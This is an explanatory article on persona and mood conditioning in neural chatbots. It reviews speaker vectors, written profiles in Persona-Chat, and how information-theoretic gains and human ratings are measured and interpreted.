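# Persona and mood conditioning in neural dialogue models: what outside information adds to replies, and how the gain is measured

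## Why a chatbot needs more than the conversation to choose a reply

A dialogue model, or chatbot, is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. Persona and mood conditioning means giving the model information that the conversation does not contain, such as who is speaking, what mood the speaker is in, or what the user likes. The persona is the character the chatbot plays, made up of background facts, a manner of speaking and a style of interaction. A mood is an emotional state that lasts over several turns and changes gradually.

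Early chatbots had whatever character a programmer wrote into them. ELIZA, from 1966, matched the user's words against hand-written templates, and its successors worked similarly until neural networks replaced them around 2015. Gao, Galley and Li explain in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) that developers of social chatbots, which offer company rather than help with a task, usually train a network to mimic large amounts of human conversation. These networks could answer almost anything, but their answers were often bland and did not reflect a consistent identity. From about 2016, researchers tried to fix both problems by adding information about the speaker.

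### Learning to reply by prediction

*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) gave an early and influential account of the method. The network reads the message one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and condenses it into a long list of numbers. It uses that list to compute, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that the reply begins with that word. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual first word. It feeds in that word and repeats the step for the next one. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these probabilities, and training makes millions of small adjustments to the network to reduce the total penalty.

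When the chatbot is in use, there is no true reply to feed in, so the network continues from its own words. The program can take the most probable word at each step, keep several of the most probable partial replies and finish with the most probable one (beam search), or draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities.

Vinyals and Le trained one network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, treating each sentence as the reply to the one before. When they asked the model what its job was, it answered that it was a lawyer, but when they asked what it did, it answered that it was a doctor. Subtitles mix lines from many characters, and the input doesn't identify the speaker.

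### Many good replies, and why the dull one wins

In *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018) give the example of someone who would add *Metropolis* to a list of films. The replies to this one message include praise for the film, a compliment to its director, a question about whether it comes from a book, and a remark about an actress cooling off on the set. But two French translations of the same sentence hardly differ.

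Entropy measures this spread. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible replies, where p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, computed the entropy of every message in DailyDialog, a collection of about 90,000 utterances from everyday conversations. "What did you do today?" has high entropy, while "What color is the sky?" has low entropy. Of the 72,000 distinct messages, 60,000 occur with only one reply, so only a minority, mostly short and frequent messages, have conflicting replies. This count understates the conflict, because "How are you?" with a different name attached each time is counted as many different messages.

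In *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models*, a student thesis written in 2017, Csáky (2019) links chatbots' dull replies to the fact that one message can have many suitable replies. The training penalty treats the one recorded reply as the only right answer. Where the same message leads to very different replies, Csáky presumes that the network learns something like their average, which lies close to generic replies. These are safe answers such as "I don't know", which follow messages of every kind and carry little content.

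In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested whether a loose link between input and output causes dull output. They took an English-to-German translation system, which normally produces sentences of the right length, and shuffled part of its training data so that English sentences were paired with unrelated German ones. The translations became shorter and emptier, which supports this explanation.

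| Training data | Output length, % of human text | Word entropy of output | Word entropy of human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 81.3 | 7.92 | 8.91 |
| Translation, no shuffling | 98.9 | 9.98 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 97.9 | 9.81 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 96.6 | 9.66 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 92.6 | 9.39 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 74.0 | 4.46 | 10.2 |

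Shuffling the translation data clearly shrinks the output, but even with three quarters of the data shuffled, the output shrinks less than it does in ordinary dialogue. It shrinks more only when all the data is shuffled, so that the English sentence has no bearing on the German one. A shuffled translation is also wrong, whereas the alternative replies to a real message are all appropriate. Wei and colleagues therefore claim only to have found one possible cause.

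Csáky's picture of averaging also needs correcting, because the penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies of the replies. A perfectly trained network would therefore not average them. Suppose a message has drawn 100 replies, of which five are "I don't know" and the other 95 are all different. The network would give "I don't know" a probability of 5% and each of the others 1%. A program that always outputs the most probable reply would then answer "I don't know" every time, although 95 of the 100 people said something specific. Jiwei Li's thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), makes the same point that interesting replies differ from one another more than dull ones do. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) also lists the search for the single most probable reply as a cause of dullness.

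Wu and colleagues attribute more of the problem to training. In their derivation, the probability a network can give to any one reply falls as the number of good replies grows, and the network ends up favoring frequent words in grammatical order, with little regard to the message. The derivation treats the words of a reply as independent choices, so it is better read as a rough explanation of this effect than as a measurement of it.

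Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, proposed a repair that leaves the input unchanged and favors replies that are more probable after the given message than after others. One version of their score is log p(R|M) − λ log p(R), where R is the reply, M the message and λ a weight. In the example above, suppose "I don't know" makes up 2% of all replies in the data and a given specific reply makes up one in 10,000. "I don't know" is then 2.5 times as likely after this message as elsewhere, and the specific reply 100 times, so with λ at 1 the specific reply scores higher. Csáky notes that the subtraction tends to produce ungrammatical sentences. It also doesn't determine which specific reply suits the speaker. Drawing replies at random has the same limit, since it makes replies less dull but doesn't stop the speaker from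 being a lawyer in one reply and a doctor in another.

Current models rarely answer "I don't know", but they have drawn a related complaint that their answers are too alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 language models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They scored the similarity between answers from 0 to 1, and in 79% of cases a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that this threshold is a weak test, because between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that express different ideas also pass it. They still found that some answers were heavily concentrated, with 80.5% of the metaphors for time in their own sample comparing it to a river. Without human answers to the same requests, nobody can tell how much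 less varied the models' answers are than people's.

The cause of low variety may also have changed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary training on example answers can leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data, which counts against Csáky's claim as a general law. Preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers, does reduce variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of people disagree, this training makes the majority's favourite answer far more common in the model's output than among those people.

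### Csáky's remedy

If a message allows many replies, more information about the situation should narrow them down. Csáky proposed conditioning the reply on four things besides the conversation: the speaker, the person addressed, the speaker's mood, and events in the outside world. Outside events cover cases like answering "How are you?" with "I got hit by a car", which follows from neither personality nor general knowledge and stops being the right answer after a week or so. Csáky calls these inputs priors, which in this literature means any extra information on which the reply depends, not the prior probabilities of Bayesian statistics.

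Csáky's ideal was a dataset in which each message, together with its priors, has exactly one correct reply, which is surely out of reach. Wei and colleagues also expected extra information to help by reducing the number of plausible replies, but they note that some of the randomness in dialogue is real and would remain however much context a model had. Csáky also noted that every added feature requires more examples, and that a vector capturing all of a person's past would be too large to train. No dataset labeled which replies depend on outside events, and only people could add those labels. In the thesis, Csáky therefore suggests keeping the personality vector small and learning general knowledge separately, from text that need not be conversation. Csáky tried a first version of this with film characters as the speakers.

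### What a prior can add, in bits

Write Z for the prior. The most it can contribute is

I(R;Z|M) = H(R|M) − H(R|M,Z).

H(R|M) is the average uncertainty about the reply once the message is known, and H(R|M,Z) is the average uncertainty once the prior is known too. The difference, I(R;Z|M), is the conditional mutual information between reply and prior given the message. It is the average number of bits by which knowing the prior reduces uncertainty about the reply, and it lies between 0 and H(R|M).

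Suppose "How are you?" has four equally likely replies, two cheerful and two gloomy. Picking one takes two yes-or-no questions, so H(R|M), the uncertainty about the reply given the message, is 2 bits. A mood label that is always right leaves two possible replies, which reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.

If the label is right only 80% of the time, a "cheerful" label gives the two cheerful replies a probability of 0.4 each and the two gloomy ones 0.1 each. The entropy is then about 1.72 bits, and the saving drops by nearly three quarters, to about 0.28 bits. This saving is an average of gains and losses. When the label is right, the probability of the true reply rises from 0.25 to 0.4, a gain of 0.68 bits; when it is wrong, the probability falls to 0.1, a loss of 1.32 bits.

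The formula also averages over messages, but a persona helps far more in answering "What do you do?" than "What color is the sky?". *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Chen, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which the model has to weigh persona against context because not every reply needs the persona.

### Where the prior comes from

The same label can be worth a full bit or nothing at all, depending on how the experimenter obtained it.

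Suppose a classifier reads the message and labels its emotion as, for example, happy or angry. The label is computed from the message alone, so H(R|M,Z) equals H(R|M) and the saving is zero. The label may still help a real network. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code, which contains the enemy's plans in the mathematical sense, although a reader without the computing power to break the code learns nothing from it. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same reasoning to features computed from a model's input. A gain from such a label therefore shows that the network was using the message poorly, and a stronger network may not need the label.

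A label computed from the true reply is more misleading. If a classifier labels the recorded reply "gloomy" and the model receives that label, the model predicts the reply better, and in the example above the test shows an improvement of a full bit. In use, the reply does not exist yet, so the label has to come from somewhere else. A developer can choose it, which controls the tone of the reply but adds no information about what this speaker would have said. A second model can predict it from the message, but then it is no more useful than any other label computed from the message.

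When a chatbot is in use, only information from outside both the message and the reply can add something new. Examples are the speaker's identity, a profile (a persona written out in a few sentences) that existed before the conversation, a record of earlier conversations, or the fact that the speaker has had an accident. Chen and colleagues list the usual forms of persona data: descriptive sentences, tables of attributes such as age and location, and user identifiers that lead to a person's past comments. Some systems instead infer the persona from dialogue history, which adds new information if the history comes from, say, last month's conversation, but not if it is already part of the model's input.

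Trained models complicate the accounting, because they only approximate the true probabilities. Let D₀ be the extra penalty per reply that a model without the prior pays for its errors, and D₁ the extra penalty of the model with it. A test then measures

measured saving = I(R;Z|M) + D₀ − D₁.

A useless prior can produce a measured gain by making learning easier, so that D₁ is smaller than D₀. The measured result can also be a loss even when the prior is informative, because the network has more input to process incorrectly and may have little labelled data to learn from. Scores on single examples can be positive or negative, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that a negative score means the model would have done better on that example by ignoring the input.

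### The measures

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the words of real replies, so lower is better. It equals 2 raised to the average penalty per token in bits. Vinyals and Le's subtitle model scored 17, meaning it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words. An older method based on counting word sequences scored 28. Their model for computer-helpdesk chats scored 8, but this doesn't show that it converses better than the subtitle model, because helpdesk chats stay within a narrow subject and its vocabulary had 20,000 words, compared with the subtitle model's 100,000.

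Bits saved per token is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of perplexity without the prior to perplexity with it. A fall in perplexity from 40 to 36 saves 0.15 bits per token, or about 1.5 bits over a ten-token reply. These figures can be compared only within one study, because they depend on the test conversations, how the text is split into tokens, and how good the model was without the prior.

BLEU and F1 measure word overlap between the chatbot's reply and one recorded reply, the reference. BLEU counts shared runs of words, usually up to four words long. F1 combines the share of the chatbot's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the chatbot's reply. Both give a lower score to a good reply that differs from the reference, and they often differ from human judges' ratings.

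Hits@1 is how often a model picks the true next reply from a list that also includes random ones. It tests recognition rather than writing. The score depends on the length of the list, so random guessing gets 5% with 20 candidates and 10% with 10.

Human raters score single replies or whole conversations. They usually judge engagingness (how enjoyable or interesting the partner was) and consistency (whether replies contradict the persona or one another). Persona detection is a more targeted test that measures how often a person can tell which of two profiles the chatbot was using. Csaky and colleagues say that human evaluation has high variance, is expensive and uses set-ups that are hard to replicate.

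A model judge is a language model that grades another model's replies. It is much cheaper than a panel of people. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item, and found that model judges match human ratings less well when answers are similar in quality and people's tastes differ, a weakness that matters particularly for personas.

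## Speaker vectors learned from Twitter and television scripts

Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, trained a network on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation and got inconsistent answers when they asked it similar questions in different words. It gave its home as Los Angeles when asked where it lived now, Madrid when asked for the city, and England when asked for the country. In other replies it was born in Canada, came from England and grew up in Texas, and its age was 16 under one wording and 18 under another. Like the subtitle model whose replies made it both a lawyer and a doctor, this network had no information about who was speaking, so Li and colleagues added the speaker's identity as an input.

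### One vector for each speaker

Li and colleagues used two LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), one to read the message and another, the decoder, to write the reply. Each LSTM processes one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. An ordinary decoder computes its next hidden state from the previous one and a vector for the latest word. Theirs adds a third input, a vector v specific to the speaker.

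At every word the decoder joins the three lists end to end and multiplies them by a matrix of learned weights. The result is four new lists: three gates with values between 0 and 1, here called keep, admit and release, and a candidate with values between −1 and 1. Multiplying number by number, it then computes

new memory = keep × old memory + admit × candidate

hidden state = release × tanh(new memory).

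The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The hidden state determines the probability of each possible next word. Since v is used in this calculation at every step, it can influence the last word of a reply as directly as the first.

The speaker vectors start as random numbers. Each time the network predicts a reply by a given user, training adjusts that user's vector and the shared weights to make the words the user actually wrote more probable. Because all users share the same weights, similar vectors make the same words more probable. Users who write alike therefore end up with similar vectors, and the model generates similar answers for them.

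Li and colleagues give the example of two users who both sound British. One has answered "in the UK" when asked where home is, and the other has never been asked. The model can still generate a British answer for the second user. This answer is a guess from writing style, so it will be wrong for someone who sounds British but lives elsewhere.

The speaker-addressee model also takes account of the person addressed. In the comedy *Friends*, Ross talks differently to his sister Monica than to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend. For speaker i and addressee j, the model computes

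V = tanh(W₁vᵢ + W₂vⱼ)

and feeds V to the decoder in place of v. W₁ and W₂ are separate learned matrices, so Ross speaking to Rachel gives a different result from Rachel speaking to Ross. The model can handle two people who have never spoken to each other if similar pairs have. But inside the tanh, Rachel contributes the same amount whoever is talking to her, so the formula probably suits the way people in general talk to Rachel better than anything peculiar to Ross and Rachel.

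### Reranking against generic replies

A speaker vector doesn't stop a search for the most probable reply from ending at "I don't know". The program therefore collected candidates of up to 20 words, using a beam search that kept 200 partial replies at a time, and reranked them by the score

log p(R|M,v) + λ log p(M|R) + γ|R|.

The first term is the probability of the reply R given the message M and the speaker. For the second term, Li and colleagues trained another network to predict the message from the reply. The message is easier to predict from "I grew up in Texas", which answers only a few questions, than from a generic reply, which could follow many different messages. The third term adjusts for the reply's length, |R|. The researchers chose the weights λ and γ that gave the best BLEU score on conversations set aside for tuning.

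By Bayes' rule, log p(M|R) equals log p(R|M) − log p(R) + log p(M), and log p(M) is the same for every candidate. The reverse network therefore penalizes replies that are common everywhere, much like the 2015 score that subtracts log p(R). Jiwei Li's thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse*, reports that judges told to favor specific replies preferred the reranked replies by a small margin. Specific replies can still be wrong, however. Asked how long it takes to learn a drill, the ordinary model answered "I don't even know" and the reranked one answered "Like 2 weeks ago!!"

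### Gains in perplexity and BLEU

The Twitter data came from 74,003 users who held frequent conversations in the first half of 2012. It contains about 24.7 million exchanges of three turns each, or 334 per user. This seems inconsistent with the average of 92 turns per user that Li and colleagues also report. The test conversations involved the same users in the following three months.

The television data has 69,565 turns by 13 characters from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. That is too little to learn conversation from, so the network first trained on more than 60 million lines of film subtitles. The speaker-addressee model could be tested only on the television scripts, because the Twitter data identified the person replying but not the person being addressed.

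| Data and measure | No speaker vector | Speaker model | Speaker-addressee model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, perplexity | 47.2 | 42.2 | – |
| Twitter, BLEU | 0.92% | 1.12% | – |
| Twitter, BLEU with reranking | 1.41% | 1.66% | – |
| Television, perplexity | 27.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| Television, BLEU | 1.60% | 1.82% | 1.83% |
| Television, BLEU with reranking | 1.70% | 1.90% | 1.88% |

On Twitter, the speaker vector reduced cross-entropy by 0.16 bits per token. Over a ten-token reply that is 1.6 bits, which makes the real reply about three times as probable under the model. On television scripts the reduction was 0.10 bits per token, and conditioning on the addressee as well increased it to 0.13. It would have been stricter to also test the network with another user's vector, to check that the gain came from having the right one.

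The BLEU scores are very low, partly because each message had only one reference reply. On an older Twitter test with up to ten references, the model without speaker vectors scored 5.82% and human replies scored 6.08%, although the human replies had one reference fewer to match. Since a model with no persona scored almost as high as people, BLEU can't show much about persona.

In relative terms, the speaker vector raised BLEU on Twitter by 22% without reranking and by 18% with it. (Li and colleagues print the second figure as 11.7%, but 1.41 to 1.66 is a rise of 17.7%.) They attribute the smaller gain to overlap between the two methods. The vector makes replies more specific, which helps less once reranking has removed many generic replies. The explanation is reasonable, but these scores are weak evidence for it. In percentage points, the vector added more with reranking (0.25) than without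 (0.20), and the relative gain shrank only because the starting score was higher. Reranking alone added 0.49 points, more than the vector did, though its weights were tuned for BLEU, which gave it an advantage.

Adding the addressee's vector did not clearly change BLEU, a result Li and colleagues attribute to the small amount of data. The vector's effect does show in some of the replies to "Do you love me?" Rachel's reply to Ross ends with the stage direction "(kisses him)", while Sheldon and Penny both answer Emily with "Of course, I love you, Emily". The model used Emily's name but hardly distinguished the two speakers.

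### What human judges saw

When asked what company it worked for, the model without speaker vectors generated "I work for a company." The answers generated with the vectors of ten randomly chosen users included retail, a cafe and a gas station, but also "I work for a company."

To test consistency, Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of related questions, such as which country and which city the speaker lives in. England and London are consistent answers, but the UK and Chicago are not. They drew 20 speakers at random for each question pair, which gave 480 response pairs from the speaker model, and collected matching answers from the reranked baseline. Five judges compared the two models' answers side by side on a five-point scale.

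After Li and colleagues dropped the ties, the speaker model did better than the baseline in 56.7% of cases. It was clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases, against 1.6% for the baseline. They don't report the number of ties, so it is hard to tell how reliable the 56.7% is. The baseline is also harder to beat than it seems, because a model that gives everybody the majority answer can often avoid contradiction. Li and colleagues point out that "I'm not pregnant" is an excellent consensus answer.

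The replies for one sample user in the paper consistently describe an 18-year-old business student from England who lives in London. Another user's replies give a hometown in Indonesia and a home in Jakarta, but the reply to "Where are you from?" is "England, you?" They also give two different ages and two subjects of study, business and psychology. The network without speaker vectors produced exactly the same "England, you?" reply to that question. The vector only shifts the probabilities, so where it carries little information about a topic, the network can still produce the most common answer in the population.

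The judges could not know the real Twitter users, so they rated only whether the answers agreed with each other. In *Guiding Variational Response Generator to Exploit Persona*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether replies resembled the person. They retrained the speaker model on posts from Douban, a Chinese social network, and on film dialogue. For each reply, 11 raters read up to 100 of the user's messages and voted on whether the reply reflected that person. On Douban, the raters judged that 9.6% of the speaker model's replies reflected the user, against 1.6% for a model without user information. For film characters, whose speech is more distinctive, the figures were 16.9% and 1.4%.

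Wu and colleagues computed BLEU on single words, on a scale from 0 to 1. It barely reflected this difference, rising from 0.29 to 0.31 on Douban and from 0.32 to 0.33 on film dialogue. They conclude that perplexity and BLEU are inadequate for judging persona. They also argue that ordinary training lets a network reduce its penalty without making much use of the user vector. Their own model, which discourages this, reached 13.4% and 22.8%, but a similar model without that feature reached 12.2% and 21.6%.

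### Csáky's film characters

Csáky tried the same idea on the same collection of film dialogue, using a transformer, the kind of network that has since replaced the LSTM in most language models. He changed only the input, adding a token for the character speaking to the start of each message and a token for the character addressed to the end. The network learned a vector for each of these tokens, as it does for words. The 8,000 most frequent characters had their own tokens, and all the others shared one.

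Perplexity fell from 17 to 15.4, a reduction of 0.14 bits per token, but BLEU also fell, from 4.7 to 4.2. No human raters judged the replies, so we can't tell from the thesis which score to believe. The sample replies don't help, because Csáky computed the scores after 16,000 training steps, before the network began to memorize its data, but found the replies at that stage generic and printed later ones instead.

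Some of those replies show that the tokens had an effect. Csáky used Ben and Mrs. Robinson from *The Graduate*, who talk to each other often in the training data. When Mrs. Robinson asks Ben "What's your name?", the model answers "Mrs. Robinson", and when Ben asks her, it answers "Benjamin". The network had connected each token with a name that it could only have learned from the dialogue, but it gave the wrong person's name.

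### Speakers who were not in the training data

Csáky split the data by conversation because splitting by film would have made every character in the test set new. The main limit of speaker vectors is that a new speaker has none. Written profiles avoid this problem because the model can read a new profile like any other text. Other researchers tried to infer a vector, or a substitute for one, from what the new speaker had written.

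Luan, Brockett and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning for Speaker-Role Adaptation in Neural Conversation Models*, adapted a model to a new user through that user's ordinary posts. Gao and colleagues note that this helps when a person's conversations are not available. The network alternated between replying to messages from the general population and reproducing the new user's posts. Both tasks shared one decoder, so the decoder and the user's vector took on that person's vocabulary. For 20 users whose conversations the network had never seen, perplexity fell from 61.2 to 43.2. The gains were large for a technical-support worker and a user fond of exclamation marks, but small for people who chatted about daily life. However, each of the 20 users had supplied at least 9,000 posts.

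*Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning* (Lin, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for adapting a dialogue model to a person from only a few dialogues. Training repeatedly adapts the network to a small sample from one person, then adjusts the starting parameters so that the next adaptation works better. Human raters found the replies more fluent and consistent than those of conventionally trained models. *Generating Personalized Dialogue via Multi-Task Meta-Learning* (Lee, Lee and Gan, 2021) describes a model that adapts to a new persona from the current conversation alone.

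*Large Scale Multi-Actor Generative Dialog Modeling* (Boyd, Puri and colleagues, 2020) replaced the stored vector with up to eight of the speaker's earlier Reddit comments, placed in the model's input. At equal model size, perplexity fell from 19.39 to 18.92, a reduction of only 0.035 bits per token. Enlarging the model from 355 million to 8.3 billion parameters gave a reduction of about 0.5 bits. Raters who compared replies written with and without the old comments saw almost no difference, even in how well the replies matched the speaker's style. The comments were the speaker's most popular ones and often had nothing to do with the conversation, which may explain part of the weak result. The conversations also ran to as many as 15 turns, so the model could often pick up the speaker's style from earlier turns.

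A recent method, described in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), does produce a vector from a handful of messages. An encoder network reads one to eight of a user's past exchanges and outputs a short vector z. The system then adds B·diag(z)·A to the weight matrices of a large language model. A and B are small matrices that all users share, and z sets how strongly each of their adjustments applies to this user. During training, the encoder reads some of a user's exchanges and the adjusted model predicts others, so z has to capture what carries over between them. The system needs no further training for a new user.

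On HiCUPID, a test of personalized assistants, a user vector based on one past exchange raised the score for personalized content from 3.57 to 5.95. Putting the same exchange in the prompt raised it only to 3.85, though prompting did not benefit from training on other users' data. With eight exchanges, the vector scored 6.24 and prompting 5.52, and on another test, PRISM, prompting scored slightly higher. Chen and colleagues also found that another user's vector, or the average of all users' vectors, worked less well than the user's own. Their vector describes the person the model is answering, so it resembles the addressee's vector in the 2016 model more than the speaker's.

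Imitating a new speaker remains difficult. Researchers now commonly put samples of the person's writing in a large language model's prompt. *TwinVoice* (2025) evaluates this approach. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gave models people's writing and compared the models' answers to personality questionnaires with those people's own answers. Most models stayed close to the population average or to their default answers, and GPT-4 was only a partial exception. Their average error could still be low, because a guess near the population average is nearly right for most people, but such a guess is inaccurate for people with unusually high or low scores.

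## Written profiles in the Persona-Chat dataset

Unlike a speaker vector, a profile written in ordinary sentences is something anyone can read and edit. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced Persona-Chat, a dataset for training chatbots on such profiles. It contains conversations between paid strangers who each play an assigned character. The ConvAI2 contest later that year used a dataset based on Persona-Chat.

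### Collecting the profiles and conversations

Zhang and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. One group invented 1,155 characters and described each in at least five sentences of up to 15 words. The example they worked from begins "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." The researchers reserved 100 profiles for tuning and another 100 for testing, so the test conversations involve characters that do not appear in the training data.

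Other workers then chatted in pairs. Each received a randomly chosen profile, could not see their partner's, and was told to chat naturally and get to know the other person. In an early trial, the workers talked too much about themselves, so Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them. The workers produced 10,907 dialogues containing 162,064 messages.

The workers' job was to act out the profiles, so the profiles probably explain more of what they wrote than five true facts about a real person would explain of that person's small talk.

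People who act out a profile also tend to reuse its words, even when asked not to. The chat software rejected messages that copied the profile, but it used only simple string matching. A model could therefore find many of the true replies by looking for words from the profile, without connecting "Ford" to "cars". To make this harder, Zhang and colleagues had another group of workers reword every profile. The new sentences had to describe a related characteristic of the same person, and the software warned workers who reused a content word. "My father worked for Ford" could become a sentence about a dad in the car industry, but it could not mention Ford.

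### How the profile memory network picks a line

The ranking version of the profile memory network chooses its reply from existing messages. It represents each text by the sum of its learned word vectors, and it compares two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. If q is the vector for the conversation so far and pᵢ the vector for line i of the profile, the network computes

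q⁺ = q + Σ sᵢpᵢ, where sᵢ = exp(sim(q,pᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(q,pⱼ)).

The weights sᵢ, called attention, add up to 1, and the lines most similar to the conversation get the largest weights. The network then picks the candidate reply most similar to q⁺.

A profile might have two lines, "I have two cats" and "I like swimming", and the question might be "Do you have any pets?" If the vectors have four directions, standing for pets, cats, dogs and swimming, the question could be (1, 0, 0, 0), the line about cats (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and the line about swimming (0, 0, 0, 1). The question's similarity to the two lines is then 0.8 and 0. The exponentials are 2.23 and 1, so the lines get weights of 0.69 and 0.31. Adding the weighted lines to the question gives q⁺ = (1.55, 0.41, 0, 0.31).

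Without the profile, the candidate replies "Yes, two cats" at (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and "Yes, a dog" at (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) both have a similarity of 0.8 to the question. Adding the profile raises the score of the reply about cats to 0.91 and lowers the score of the reply about a dog to 0.76.

The network matches topics and has no separate check on whether a reply is true of the character. In the example, if the word "no" adds little to a sum of word vectors, "No, I have no pets" lies close to (1, 0, 0, 0) and scores 0.95, higher than both earlier scores. In one of the sample chats that Zhang and colleagues print, a model whose profile includes two cats replies, "I do not have pets."

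That model was a variant called the key-value profile memory network. It computes q⁺, looks up similar conversations in the training data, adds the replies that followed them, and then ranks the candidates.

The generative version generates its own reply with an LSTM, as Li and colleagues' speaker model did. Its decoder recalculates its attention to the profile lines at every word, so it can draw on one line at the start of a reply and another at the end. Zhang and colleagues compared this version with an ordinary network that received the profile as extra text before the conversation.

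### The effect of rewording

For hits@1, the models chose among 20 candidates.

| Model and measure | No profile | Original profile | Reworded profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, profile prepended: perplexity | 38.08 | 40.53 | 40.65 |
| Generative, profile memory: perplexity | 38.08 | 34.54 | 38.21 |
| Word-matching baseline: hits@1 | 0.214 | 0.410 | 0.207 |
| Ranking, profile memory: hits@1 | 0.318 | 0.509 | 0.354 |
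| Ranking, key-value profile memory: hits@1 | 0.349 | 0.511 | 0.351 |

With the original profile, the generative memory network lowered loss by 0.14 bits per token, close to the 0.16-bit reduction from speaker vectors on Twitter. Prepending the same profile raised loss by 0.09 bits. Both networks had identical information, so the 0.23-bit gap comes entirely from how well each one used it. F1, which measures word overlap, rose only from 0.168 to 0.172.

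Rewording the profiles removed the entire improvement in perplexity and about four fifths of the ranking network's gain in hits@1. The word-matching baseline only counts shared words, giving rare ones more weight, yet the original profiles nearly doubled its score. With reworded profiles, it did slightly worse than with none. Much of the models' apparent use of the persona was therefore recognition of repeated words.

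Word matching explains only part of the drop, because rewording the profiles also removed information. For example, "I like to build model spaceships" became "I enjoy working with my hands", which leaves out the spaceships. The workers had used the original sentences in their chats, so even a perfect model would have done worse with the reworded ones.

The wording of the training profiles also mattered. The scores of 0.509 and 0.354 come from a network trained on reworded profiles. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on the original profiles, it scored 0.473 with original test profiles and 0.302 with reworded ones, below the 0.318 it scored with no profile. A network that can succeed in training by matching words learns to rely on matching them, so a reworded profile misleads it.

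The partner's profile lowered the ranking score, hits@1, from 0.318 to 0.299 when used alone and from 0.509 to 0.467 when added to the speaker's own profile. Zhang and colleagues note that most workers talked about their own interests, which explains why the partner's profile was of little use but not why it did harm. The attention formula may explain the harm. Its weights always add up to 1, so the network mixes profile lines into q even when none of them is relevant, and lines about the partner favor replies in which the speaker claims the partner's details, such as having cats, as their own. The generative network has additional learned weights that can shrink the profile's contribution, and there the partner's original profile helped a little, lowering perplexity from 38.08 to 36.42.

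### What the human ratings can support

For the human evaluation, Mechanical Turk workers chatted with a model in the same setting, believing their partner was another worker. They rated the model's fluency, engagingness and consistency from 1 to 5. For persona detection, they chose which of two profiles, the model's own or a random one, belonged to their partner. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 dialogues per model. The two ranking models in this test used the key-value network.

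Each average has a reported standard deviation s, so we can check whether a difference could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference between two averages is √(s₁²/100 + s₂²/100). For engagingness in the ranking pair, this is √(0.98²/100 + 1.17²/100) = 0.153. The fall from 3.88 to 3.50 is 0.38, or about 2.5 standard errors. The same calculation gives the other rows, with standard deviations in parentheses.

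| Rating | No profile | With profile | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: fluency | 3.81 (1.14) | 3.97 (0.94) | +0.16 | 0.15 | +1.1 |
| Ranking: engagingness | 3.88 (0.98) | 3.50 (1.17) | −0.38 | 0.15 | −2.5 |
| Ranking: consistency | 3.36 (1.37) | 3.44 (1.30) | +0.08 | 0.19 | +0.4 |
| Ranking: persona detection | 0.59 (0.49) | 0.81 (0.39) | +0.22 | 0.06 | +3.5 |
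| Generative: fluency | 3.17 (1.10) | 3.08 (1.40) | −0.09 | 0.18 | −0.5 |
| Generative: engagingness | 3.18 (1.41) | 3.13 (1.39) | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.3 |
| Generative: consistency | 2.98 (1.45) | 3.14 (1.26) | +0.16 | 0.19 | +0.8 |
| Generative: persona detection | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.72 (0.45) | +0.21 | 0.07 | +3.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that annotators scored models with a profile as more consistent, although not more engaging. But both gains in consistency are smaller than one standard error, and averaged over the two pairs, the gain is still only 0.9 standard errors. Chance alone often produces differences of less than two standard errors. The test was also too small to rule out an effect of profiles on consistency. A true gain of 0.16 would need about 580 dialogues per model to reach two standard errors, and a gain of 0.08 would need about 2,200.

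Persona detection clearly improved in both pairs, but it measures something weaker than consistency. The model that generated a denial of having pets also generated several statements that it was a writer, which matched its profile, so a worker could easily have identified the profile despite the contradiction. Later researchers trained classifiers to detect such contradictions directly.

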